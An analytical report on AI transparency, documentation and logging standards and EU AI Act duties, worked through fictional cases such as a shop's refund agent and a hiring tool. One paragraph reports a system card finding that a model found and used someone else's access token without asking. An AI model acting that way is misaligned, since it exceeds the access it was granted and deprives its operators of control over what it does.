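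Bystanders include people whom customers mention, such as the friend who is to receive a lamp. The agent gets levels 1 and 2 because it opens each chat by disclosing that it is an AI system and a privacy notice explains what the shop stores, even if that notice is three clicks away. The *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media, are stricter on this point, since under them consumers should get information in a clear, accessible and timely manner.

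The shop would show a certifier its specification and the results of trying the agent on 500 old complaints. RoboTED's manufacturer offered roughly the same for level 2, plus a safety certificate. A test copy of the agent connected to invented accounts might be enough for level 3, if it counts as a simulation. The shop is unlikely to get past level 3, because its supplier doesn't disclose what is in the training data.

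For investigators, the shop saves the text of every chat, which is the nearest equivalent to playing back a robot's surroundings. But it discards the order records the agent consulted and the standing instructions the model received with each message. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the model's complete inputs among the things needed to reconstruct an incident. The agent therefore scores 1, and would reach level 2 if the shop kept those inputs and a timestamped record of the agent's actions. The shop's supplier may not have a copy, since OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers agreements under which they store no data by default.

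The shop has certified quality management but no ethical risk assessment, so its score for lawyers is 1. Suppose the agent gives a customer's new address to a former partner who pretends to be her. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a bare log may show that the agent sent a message without showing that it contained protected data. The log also wouldn't show whether any human had the authority and time to step in. A higher score for lawyers wouldn't necessarily help, because the levels in the worked cases concern the company's procedures, not the contents of its logs.

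| Group | RoboTED | nextVac's cleaner (targets) | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, with 3 and 4 in dispute |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Certifiers | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The standard does not cover what AI agents disclose to each other. That exclusion probably seemed harmless in 2021, but it would apply if a customer used an AI agent to dispute a refund with a company's agent.

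### Compliance and understanding

The furniture shop's agent would still comply with IEEE 7001 if the shop deleted its chat records, test results and help page. The agent says that it is an AI system, which is enough to reach one level of transparency for one stakeholder group, and the standard requires no more than that. Yet the standard's stated purpose is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

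Winfield and colleagues reply that companies should report every group's result, that the lowest level may be adequate for a harmless system with a narrow use, and that safety-critical systems should generally score higher. This is reasonable advice for an honest company, but a less scrupulous one will put "compliant with IEEE 7001" on its website and leave out the scores. The drafters could have prevented this by requiring companies to publish all five results to comply.

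A more basic weakness is that a level shows that information exists, not that anyone has understood it. An unwieldy 300-page manual can earn the same level as a clear one. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation by its effect, as information that contributes to understanding by a representative member of its target group. Under this definition, an assessor would have to test people, for example by giving twenty nurses the cleaning robot's manual and asking each what the robot will do when a bed blocks the corridor. If fourteen answered correctly, the score would be 70 per cent, which is much closer to a measurement in the ordinary sense than "level 1" is.

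Such tests cost more than checking for a manual, and the result depends on which nurses take part and what they are asked. The drafters also report that they sometimes couldn't foresee what a group would want transparency for, and that without a purpose it was hard to say what to require or how to measure compliance. A standard for every autonomous system can't specify the twenty questions, though one for autonomous hospital cleaners could.

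Winikoff and colleagues object to what the levels leave out. In the standard's own example of a medical diagnosis system, doctors should get levels 1 to 4, but the part on explanations doesn't cover whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasons or how confident the system is. The researchers' rival scoresheet covers both, and also covers how well the system works. The levels for users, like IEEE's 2019 definition, don't cover how well the system works, so a hospital could buy a system with four of the five levels and never learn how often its diagnoses are wrong.

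The rival scoresheet has no numbers and doesn't divide people into groups. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that people take on the viewpoints of different roles at different times. The same nurse may operate the cleaner in the morning, walk around it at noon and give evidence about it a year later. This is a good reason to give her several kinds of information, but a weaker reason to stop scoring them separately, since she still needs different information on each occasion.

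### Levels that became easy to reach

When Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. They conceded that several of the higher levels needed techniques that nobody could yet readily apply, including ways to verify systems that learn. They still saw value in scoring these systems, arguing that an assessment is especially valuable when it exposes gaps, because people need to know when a system scores low.

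The answer was sound for a system that visibly couldn't explain itself, but language models have weakened it, because almost any chatbot, including the shop's agent, will now produce a plausible reply to "why did you do that?" Levels meant to challenge designers now look easy to reach, although researchers haven't solved the problem that made them hard. A higher score also isn't always better for the user. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation features made people over-confident in a model, and Winikoff and colleagues argue that an invented explanation can be worse than none. By that reasoning, an agent with only a decent help page may serve customers better than one that also makes up its reasons. Leue and colleagues would make correctness part of the definition of an explanation, which would give an assessor grounds for refusing the level to an agent that invents them.

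The standard also gives designers no advice on how to build the features it requires. For example, *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) criticises it for working at the level of processes and specifying no data structure for recording individual events. Winfield and colleagues regard 7001 as an umbrella standard, under which later standards (7001.1, 7001.2 and so on) would give precise definitions for cars, healthcare and other fields. They named such standards as one sign of its success. IEEE's page for the standard lists no other active projects or standards from the working group.

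### Use since 2022

Published scores for real products are hard to find. The clearest practical use of IEEE 7001 is in a laboratory. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* draws on experiments in which researchers used the standard to design a condition where a service robot was more transparent to the people dealing with it. The robot gave more and better information and supported it with gestures, and signs in the room provided further information. The standard is a sensible source of design ideas, but using it this way doesn't test its scale.

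Winfield took part in assessing a real machine, which McGinn, Scott and colleagues describe in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*. The case is close to the fictional nextVac one, but the team set out to combine a planning tool called the ethics canvas with the risk assessment in BS 8611. IEEE runs a separate certification programme, CertifAIEd, which also covers transparency. Its criteria (IEEE, 2022) have up to three levels, so even within IEEE there is no single scale.

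Other ways of evaluating transparency are no more settled. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* reviews 28 studies from 2019 to July 2025. Checklists were the most common method, used in nine of the studies. The review also found persistent gaps in benchmarking and stakeholder involvement. Winikoff and colleagues acknowledge that only they had used their scoresheet.

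IEEE 7001's drafters likewise invented both of their robots and scored them themselves, so their cases don't test whether independent assessors would agree. Assessors would probably agree about a manual or a data log. The shop's agent is harder to score, since after reading the same chats, one assessor could give it levels 1, 3 and 4 for users and another only level 1. A simple experiment would be to have several teams score the same ten products separately and compare the results.

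## What must be written down before release?

Several levels of IEEE 7001 depend on whether a document exists, even if it contains very little. The ISO/IEC 12792 taxonomy and the EU AI Act have the most detailed lists of what to document, and a company can supply most of this information without understanding its model. The supermarket chain's bought-in software for sorting job applications is a good test case for these lists because hiring is one of the Act's high-risk areas.

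### The ISO/IEC taxonomy

The European edition of the taxonomy, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), is identical to the international text. National standards bodies had until May 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any standard that conflicted with it. ISO/IEC (2025) charges 181 Swiss francs for a copy, so a job applicant must pay to learn what she could ask about.

The taxonomy has four levels. The context level covers a system's surroundings, such as its effects on workers, consumers and the environment. At the system level, a company describes the finished product, including the uses it recommends or rules out. The model level covers the trained component inside the product and the features it extracts from the input. Features are measurable properties such as years of experience. Datasets have their own level because companies reuse them across products.

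| Level | Main items | What the hiring-software company might write |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | Recruiters will read applications in ranked order and may skim the bottom of the list |
| System | Purposes, capabilities, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, logging, quality and performance | Ranks applicants for shop-floor jobs; unsuitable for promotions |
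| Model | Technology, features, building procedure, dependence on other models, functional correctness | Another company's language model reads the form, and a small model of our own turns the result into a score |
| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | 300,000 applications from 2019 to 2024, few of them from people over 60 |

Some of the less obvious headings are among the most useful. The company could use "comparison with alternative systems" to say whether its tool does better than a recruiter using a checklist. It could use "configuration management" to explain how it tracks versions and settings, since nobody can trace a rejection to the model that produced it without those records. Another heading covers models in "evolutive systems", whose behaviour can change without any explicit action by the developer. A hiring tool that adjusted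 its ranking whenever a recruiter overruled it would be one example, and a description written at release would soon be out of date.

The taxonomy allows for companies that build on a model somebody else trained. If the hiring tool contains an open-source general-purpose model, the software company writes its own system-level description, refers readers to the original developer's documentation for that model, and adds a section on any model it trained itself. It can leave out the original developer's recommended and precluded uses if they are irrelevant to its product. This spares readers irrelevant material, but it lets the company with the most to lose from a warning decide whether the warning is relevant. If the developer advised against using the model to rank people for jobs, that advice is clearly relevant to the hiring tool and should stay.

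CEN-CENELEC gives some good reasons for leaving a heading blank. Source code may be proprietary, and publishing what data labellers earned could invade their privacy. A company that makes an entirely new type of system has no rival to compare it with. Much more broadly, an organisation can weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure and define the level of transparency that its use case needs. The costs listed are legitimate ones, such as harm to people or society and breaches of law or contract, but they are only examples, so an organisation could also count embarrassment as a cost. The draft that went out for comment, SIST's *Information technology* (2024), had no separate clause on these limits, so they have at least become more prominent since.

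The taxonomy therefore sets no threshold. A company has used it whether it writes one sentence or twenty pages under "functional limitations". Even the four levels are optional. The standard says that all of them "can be considered", and in standards "can" is weaker than "should", which marks a recommendation. The standard applies to any organisation and any use of AI, and a rule strict enough for a tumour detector would be excessive for a spam filter. ISO/IEC intends it as a basis for later standards on particular technologies, industries or regions, and those could set thresholds.

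Serwano, a manager at Britain's standards body, also describes the draft as a starting point in his post *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*. He notes that it doesn't cover how society and the environment affect a system's performance. This gap matters for hiring because a model's error rate can rise as application forms and jobs change, even if nobody has changed the model.

ISO/IEC originally intended to include annexes with forms for different readers, similar to Google's Model Cards, IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes. The published edition has one short annex of example templates, which is informative and therefore not binding. A buyer can make the taxonomy stricter by writing it into a contract. The supermarket, for example, could require an entry under every heading or a written reason for leaving it blank.

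### The file and the instructions

The AI Act makes many of these headings mandatory. Once the postponed requirements take effect, the provider of a high-risk system will have to produce one document for authorities and another for deployers.

The technical documentation under Article 11 is for authorities and for notified bodies, the independent assessors that check some products before sale. The provider must draw it up before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and retain it for ten years. Annex IV lists the contents. For the hiring tool they would include:

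- the intended purpose, and how this version relates to earlier ones
- the steps of development, including any pre-trained model from another company and what the provider did to it
- the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise for
- datasheets on the training data, covering where it came from and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned it
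- test procedures and metrics, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes
- arrangements for risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale.

The entry on what the system optimises for may be the most revealing. A model trained on past interview invitations learns to reproduce recruiters' past decisions, which is different from finding good staff, and one accurate sentence in this entry would make that clear to an authority. The signatures matter for traceability because they link a test result to a person who can answer questions about it.

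*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), written when the Act was still a draft, classes these duties as "compliance-oriented transparency" because they are meant to ensure that providers follow the regulation. Some amendments proposed at the time would have added exceptions to protect intellectual property, and critics complained that the duties went too far. The final law kept the wording on general logic and key design choices. It also kept a requirement, added by the Czech presidency of the EU Council, that providers describe, where relevant, how users can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

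The supermarket has no right to see this file. Under Article 13 it gets instructions for use, which must be concise, complete, correct and clear. They cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy and whatever might affect it, the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, the measures for human oversight, and maintenance. They must also include performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". Annex IV requires the file to include accuracy by group without that qualification. It's hard to see when such figures would be inappropriate for a tool that ranks people, but a provider could still argue that they are and leave them out of the instructions. The supermarket then couldn't learn from the instructions that the tool misses older applicants, although the authority could find this in the file.

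The supermarket must also follow the instructions, because Article 26 requires deployers to do so. This gives a provider some room to shift responsibility to its customers. For example, it could write that a human must read every application in full, even though it knows that customers buy the software to avoid doing this.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns Article 13 into a checklist that covers model cards, datasheets, notices that identify the AI, statements of limitations and known risks, and explanations of technical terms. The list is workable but broader than the article, which concerns deployers and not the general public. Like many levels of IEEE 7001, it also mostly tests whether an item is present, so "results may vary" might pass as a disclosed limitation.

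The rejected applicant receives neither document. Article 86 entitles her to ask the supermarket to explain the software's part in a decision that significantly affects her, but the supermarket can tell her only what it knows.

The 2026 amendments did not change the required contents of either document. Small companies could already submit the technical documentation in a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. The amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover. Many makers of hiring software would qualify. Software that ranks applicants is no safer for them when a small company makes it, so a good simplified form would cut background description and keep the test results.

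### Documents for general-purpose models

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and are built into other companies' products. Its duties already apply, and the 2026 amendments did not change what the documents must contain.

The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers the training and testing process, evaluation results, data, computing power and energy use. Companies that build on the model get a shorter set of information, and the public gets a summary of the content used for training. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the documents for authorities or other companies, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic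 risk.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the information for authorities and for other companies in one document. Each row lists an item, such as the acceptable use policy or the origin of the training data, and tick marks show which readers are entitled to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the code is voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

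The form simplifies the developer's work by leaving only one document to maintain, but it is less useful to the company that makes the hiring tool. Under Article 53, companies building on a model should get a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. However, the annex that sets the minimum contents mainly covers technical matters such as architecture, input formats and the type and provenance of data, and does not list error rates. The toolmaker must therefore measure those itself. It should do so anyway, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know how the model will treat applicants for supermarket jobs.

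### Management standards and the European drafts

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, also requires many documents, most of them about the organisation. A certified company needs a written AI policy, records of its risk and impact assessments, the results of internal audits, and a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out any others in the standard's annex.

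Some of those controls concern the product. A company that adopts them documents the system's design and development, has a process for recording where data came from, and determines what technical documentation each group of readers needs. So the company decides what the documentation contains, much as it does under the taxonomy. An auditor could fault the hiring-software company for never making that decision, but not for leaving out error rates by age, which the standard does not require.

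*AI Cards* (2024), a proposal for machine-readable documentation, draws its headings from ISO/IEC 42001 and from ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management. For example, the documentation of a risk assessment should list each risk with its likelihood, severity, sources and consequences. *AI Cards* treats the two standards as a stopgap that helps identify headings but is not enough to meet the AI Act. The Commission instead requested a European standard on quality management, EN 18286. An official list from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), shows it as published.

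The European standard on transparency is unfinished. It is now Part 2 of the EN 18229 series, but the drafters have moved transparency between parts so often that older references to the series are misleading. In *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), a record from Serbia's standards body, ISS, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. In ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By March 2026, in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), transparency shared Part 3 with human oversight. The July list from Portail Qualité has logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3.

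The list has all three as under development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines the scope of Part 2 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. Parts 1 and 3 have reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies and others comment on a complete draft. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* records that Part 1 went to enquiry on 28 May 2026. The German enquiry on Part 3 ran until 7 October.

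artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that a formal vote normally follows the enquiry. Because the AI standards were behind schedule, the European bodies decided to skip the vote whenever the enquiry has a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exceptional procedure, which leaves comments from the enquiry for the standard's next version. Providers get a text sooner but may have to organise their documents around a clause that commenters have already found faulty.

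The draft of Part 3 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has clauses on instructions for use, technical documentation, and testing for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. An annex matches the draft's contents to the Act's requirements. A provider deciding what to put in the instructions will therefore have to read several standards, and DIN charges at least €105 for this draft alone.

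### From datasheets to system cards

Researchers had worked out much of this content before legislators adopted it. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed documenting datasets with sheets modelled on those that accompany electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses would be unsuitable, and who will maintain it. Annex IV of the AI Act uses the word "datasheets" for much the same thing.

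Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document that gives a trained model's intended and unsuitable uses, the data used to test it, and its results broken down by group. One of their sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, a difference that an average over all the photographs would have hidden.

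A page or two can describe a smile detector fairly well because it does only one thing. Laboratories that build chatbots, which do thousands of things, now publish much longer system cards that cover a model together with its safeguards. These cards contain more about how a model behaves than about how it was made. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card on the model's risks but withheld the model's size and how it had built the training data, citing competition and safety.

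Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, follows the same pattern on a larger scale. It describes the training data by broad category, such as public web pages, non-public data from third parties, data from users who had agreed to its use, and text generated by other models. Much more of the card is devoted to test results, which cover the model's skill at coding and reasoning, its response to harmful requests, its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and its potential to help someone build a weapon.

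The card also reports specific failures. In one case the model lacked the login it needed for a task, so it searched for an access token and used one it had identified as somebody else's, without asking. Such a report is useful because customers can act on it, for instance by keeping stray credentials out of the model's reach, but it doesn't show how often to expect such behaviour. A company that wants to rank job applicants with the model would still have to run its own tests, because no general card can cover its particular applicants and application form.

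### A hiring tool, entry by entry

The table below gives two versions of the same four entries for the hiring tool. The tool and its numbers are fictional. The supermarket normally rejects applicants who score below the cut-off of 60.

| Entry | Vague | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps retailers find the best talent. | Ranks applications for shop-floor jobs in Ireland, made on the chain's own form in English, so that recruiters read the likeliest candidates first. Unsuitable for management jobs, promotions and dismissals. |
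| Error rates by group | Finds over 90 per cent of suitable applicants. Our tests confirm that it is fair. | We tested the tool on 4,000 past applications. It scored below the cut-off 108 of 1,350 suitable applicants under 50 (8 per cent) and 45 of 250 aged 50 or over (18 per cent). It missed 6 of the 40 who had declared a disability, too few for a reliable rate. |
| Known failures | Unusual formatting may affect results. | If an attached CV has two columns, the tool may overlook a previous job. It did so in 31 of 200 test files. Recruiters should read two-column CVs themselves. |
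| Conditions of use | Keep a human in the loop. | Before rejecting anyone who scores from 45 to 59, a trained recruiter reads the application without seeing the score. In our test, 128 of the 153 missed applicants were in this band. Repeat the test every year and whenever the form changes. |

The vague claim about error rates is true, since the tool missed 153 of 1,600 suitable applicants (9.6 per cent) and found over 90 per cent. But most of the suitable applicants were under 50, so the average mostly reflects their low error rate. The claim would give the supermarket no information about the older applicants, whom the tool missed more than twice as often.

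The adequate entry gives counts as well as percentages, which lets a reader work out how far to trust them. If a test finds an error rate p among n people, the true rate probably lies within about

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For applicants aged 50 or over, p is 0.18 and n is 250, which gives a range of 13 to 23 per cent. The range for younger applicants is about 7 to 9 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. For the 40 applicants with a disability, the range is 4 to 26 per cent. The tool might treat them better than average or far worse, and the company is right to say it doesn't know. To find out, it would need more test cases and more data about disability, which EU law protects as health data. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

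These rates depend on who decided that an applicant was "suitable". Suppose two recruiters graded the 4,000 applications without seeing the tool's scores. The error rates then measure disagreement with those recruiters, and if they also undervalued older people, the real gap is wider than 10 percentage points. A really good entry would include a sentence on this where Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system.

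The condition about scores from 45 to 59 is useful because it follows from the error rates. Suppose 38 of the 45 older applicants whom the tool missed were in that band. If recruiters recognised all 38, the error rate for older applicants would fall from 18 per cent to about 3 per cent (7 in 250). Recruiters in a hurry will recognise fewer, especially if they rely on the ranking, so the draft's clause on automation bias matters. An instruction to "keep a human in the loop" doesn't specify which applications the supermarket's recruiters should review or what they should look for.

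Both columns are acceptable under ISO/IEC 12792. An authority could object under Article 13 that the vague entries are neither complete nor clear, but the article doesn't specify how many groups a provider must test or how many people each group needs. A finished Part 2 of EN 18229 could at least provide a method for deciding these numbers.

Until then, a provider has reasons to prefer the vague column. The adequate column required thousands of graded applications, and the 18 per cent figure could be used as evidence in an age discrimination claim. The adequate column also commits the provider to a figure that customers can check against their own results. For the same reasons, the supermarket needs the figure before it rejects any applicants.

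Even the better column is limited by what testers thought to try, and more careful writing wouldn't remove that limit. The company knows about two-column CVs because one of its testers tried them.

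## What must a system record while it runs?

Suppose a recruiter notices, a few months after the supermarket starts using the hiring tool, that people who apply by phone get unusually low scores. The cause is an update to the phone form that cuts off the last page. To find out how many applicants this affected, the supermarket needs to know which forms the tool has received since the update and how it scored them. Nobody can recreate that information later, so designers have to decide in advance what a running system will store.

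### The legal minimum

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. These records, or logs, must help people spot situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose.

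For most systems, the article doesn't list what a log must contain. The hiring tool could record every start-up and error message for years and still miss the cut-off forms, because the software was working normally. An authority might object that such a log didn't help anyone spot a risk, but it would have to rely on the article's very general wording.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a railway station with a police watchlist. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If the police stop the wrong man, these records should make it possible to trace how the mistake happened. The log doesn't have to include pictures that produced no match, so it can't be used to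 work out how often the system missed people who were on the list. That seems reasonable, since the alternative is to store the face of everyone who passes through the station.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 (reproduced on the European Commission's website) gives deployers the same duty. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the 2026 amendments left the six-month minimum for deployers unchanged.

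The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. In Ireland, a rejected applicant normally has six months to bring a discrimination claim, and up to twelve if she has a good reason for the delay. A supermarket that deletes its logs on the first permitted day could destroy the evidence shortly before she asks for it. The requirement to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" ought to prevent this, but the supermarket is the first to judge what is appropriate.

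Both duties also cover only logs that the organisation controls. If the hiring tool runs on the provider's servers, the supermarket may control none of the logs. If the tool calls another company's language model, that company may hold the only record of exactly what the model received and have no duty under either article to keep it.

### What an entry contains

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is much more detailed. National bodies voted on it between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage, so the finished text may differ in detail. Its European counterpart, Part 1 of EN 18229, had just gone out for comment. Catalogue entries list European publication of both standards for mid-2027, about six months before the duties for stand-alone systems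 start.

Smith explains that ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. Here, the ISO standard supplies the technical content, while the European standard connects it to the AI Act, and following the European standard can give a presumption of conformity. A provider will probably need both, because the European draft makes parts of the ISO standard compulsory.

ISO/IEC defines a log as a store of information about events, organised into entries. An entry can include:

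- a timestamp
- a source identifier, for the component or person that produced the entry
- an event code, such as an error, an inference (the model producing an output) or a user's override
- the payload, meaning the actual content, such as input features and output values
- a severity level, so that staff can filter out routine entries.

A trigger is a condition that makes the system write an entry. Some triggers come from ordinary operation, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests. Others come from automated monitoring, which checks for bias, deliberate attempts to fool the model, inputs outside the range the system was designed for, and drift (a gradual change in how a model performs). Human oversight also triggers entries, such as when a recruiter overrules a score. In the supermarket's case, monitoring for unusual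 inputs might have caught the faulty phone form within a day, because so many applications were suddenly missing the last page.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association for electrical engineering, lists the information that logs must capture. Most of it concerns errors: the code and message, the severity, the operation that failed, any retries or fallback, and how the system recovered. The rest includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The list works well for software that crashes but less well for a learned model, which can give a wrong answer without any part of the system failing.

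The draft only recommends timestamps, but if a system uses them, they must be accurate enough for the type of event. The order of entries should match the order of events where technically feasible. This can matter a lot when several programs write to one log. If a payment service's clock runs five seconds slow, the log may show that an agent paid a refund before it looked up the order, and an investigator may wrongly conclude that the agent didn't check the order first.

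Logging must also let users link related entries, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. For an agent that uses several tools, giving related entries a shared reference number would achieve most of this with almost no overhead.

The draft's requirements for documentation are stricter than its requirements for the log itself. Where applicable, the provider must explain and justify its criteria for which events are relevant and which of those to log. It must do the same for the precision of its timestamps and for any limits it sets because of privacy, memory or processing power. It must also specify what happens if the log's memory fills up. A hospital robot might overwrite its oldest entries, stop recording or stop working, and the hospital should know which before an accident. The justifications also help investigators check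 whether the provider left a gap in the log deliberately.

The organisation's own rules determine who may read, write or delete entries. According to VDE, third parties can have access only if they have permission and can guarantee to store the logs securely, keep them confidential and delete them when they no longer need them. An auditor can guarantee all this, but a rejected job applicant probably can't, so she will depend on a lawyer or an authority to read the log for her.

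### What the European draft adds

CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18229-1 defines traceability specifically for Article 12. The logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system operated in line with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The hiring tool's log could meet this definition by showing that version 4.2 was ranking applicants for shop-floor jobs, even if it didn't show why the tool rejected a particular applicant. IEEE wanted much more in 2016, when it compared traceability to a flight recorder. The definition also doesn't require that the deployer or the person affected be able to reconstruct anything.

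The draft defines an event more broadly, as a change in a state or in a set of circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. For example, suppose a recruiter is supposed to read every application that scores between 45 and 59. Skipping one would not normally produce a log entry, so the designers must make the system detect the missing review.

The draft also requires the provider to determine a level of traceability. The requirements depend on the hazardous situations that the provider has identified, whereas IEEE 7001 has numbered levels for investigators. If the resulting harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This is better than a flat six-month period because, if software that reads scans misses a tumour, the patient may not find out for two years.

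However, a hazard that the provider overlooks adds no logging requirements. The draft tries to reduce this problem with a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. It also groups events by purpose, with separate clauses for analysing hazardous situations, detecting substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and helping deployers monitor the system.

### Knowing what to record

Reassessment is necessary because developers and others "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", as ISO/IEC acknowledge in the introduction to their draft. What matters can also change later, as users' needs change or the system starts to interact with other AI systems. ISO/IEC add that it is often unclear whether a system can adapt its own logging or a human has to reconfigure it.

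Aviation had the same difficulty and took decades to reduce it. The Australian scientist David Warren proposed a cockpit recorder in the 1950s, after several unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. Early flight data recorders stored only a few measurements, such as altitude, airspeed and heading. When a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991, its recorder held five measurements, which did not include the rudder's position, and the US National Transportation Safety Board could not at first determine the cause. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, and its recorder held 13 measurements but also lacked the rudder's position. Investigators eventually concluded that in both cases the rudder had probably moved opposite to the pilots' command. US regulators later required new airliners to record 88 measurements, including the positions of the control surfaces.

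The flight recorder inspired the demand for AI traceability, but engineers needed repeated crashes to learn what it should record. Recorders can also overwrite evidence too soon. In January 2024 an Alaska Airlines jet lost a panel from its fuselage in flight and landed safely, but its cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the incident before anyone switched it off.

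In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Marina Jirotka and Alan Winfield, who later helped to write IEEE 7001, proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry a device that continuously records sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that without this record, investigators could not discover why a robot had caused an accident and nobody could establish accountability. The proposal is hard to apply to learned systems, because their designers may not know which internal states are relevant.

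UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane. Each car must record when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second. A note to the regulation equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use, so the records contain little data.

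The record can be this small because its main purpose is to establish whether the car or the driver was in control. It would settle that question quickly, but it wouldn't show why the car failed to detect a stationary lorry, because it doesn't have to include camera footage. Regulators can't rely on one obvious question when deciding what an AI agent must record, because the agent's mistakes can start in any of the tools it uses.

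### One wrong refund

One example is the online furniture shop's customer-service agent, which uses an order database, a search tool for the shop's policies and a payment service. The agent isn't a high-risk system, so Article 12 doesn't require the shop to log anything. The refund below and its figures are fictional.

A customer ordered an £85 chair on 8 January, received it on 12 January and sent it back on 22 February, 41 days later. The shop's limit is 30 days. On 1 March the agent gave her a refund anyway, and a clerk noticed the following week. A good log would contain these entries, all with the same conversation number:

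| Time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Customer | Asks whether she can still have a refund for the chair |
| 14:02:12 | Language model | Decides to look up the order. Model version, version of the shop's instructions, full input |
| 14:02:14 | Order database | Chair, £85, ordered 8 January, delivered 12 January, returned 22 February |
| 14:02:15 | Language model | Decides to search the returns policy. Full input |
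| 14:02:16 | Policy search | "Christmas returns", version 3: 60 days for orders placed before 25 December |
| 14:02:19 | Language model | Decides to refund £85. Reason given: returned within 60 days. Full input |
| 14:02:20 | Payment service | Pays £85 on the agent's authority. Human approval not required below £100 |
| 14:02:22 | Language model | Tells the customer that the refund is on its way. Full input |
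| 9 March, 10:15 | Accounts clerk | Marks the refund as wrong |

With this log, the investigation might take five minutes. The search tool returned an expired Christmas policy, and the model did not apply the condition that the order had to be placed before 25 December. The shop should remove old policies from the search tool and look for other refunds that relied on the expired one. The model wrote the reason in the 14:02:19 entry, and that reason may not be what produced the decision, but the investigator can at least see that the model received the policy.

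No component reported an error, so a log focused on errors would have missed the whole episode. A log using ISO/IEC's triggers for user requests and outcomes would have captured the question and the payment. But the most useful entry is the policy text, and the draft lists stored data only among the sources that a log "can include". Whether the shop records the policy text depends on how well it has assessed the risks.

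Each missing field would leave a different question open:

| Missing field | What nobody could find out |
|---|---|
| Conversation number | Which of the day's payments belongs to this customer's request |
| Accurate timestamps | Whether the agent checked the order before it paid |
| Versions of the model and instructions | Whether a recent update caused the mistake, and which other refunds it affected |
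| Order data as the agent received it | Whether the dates were wrong then and somebody corrected them later |
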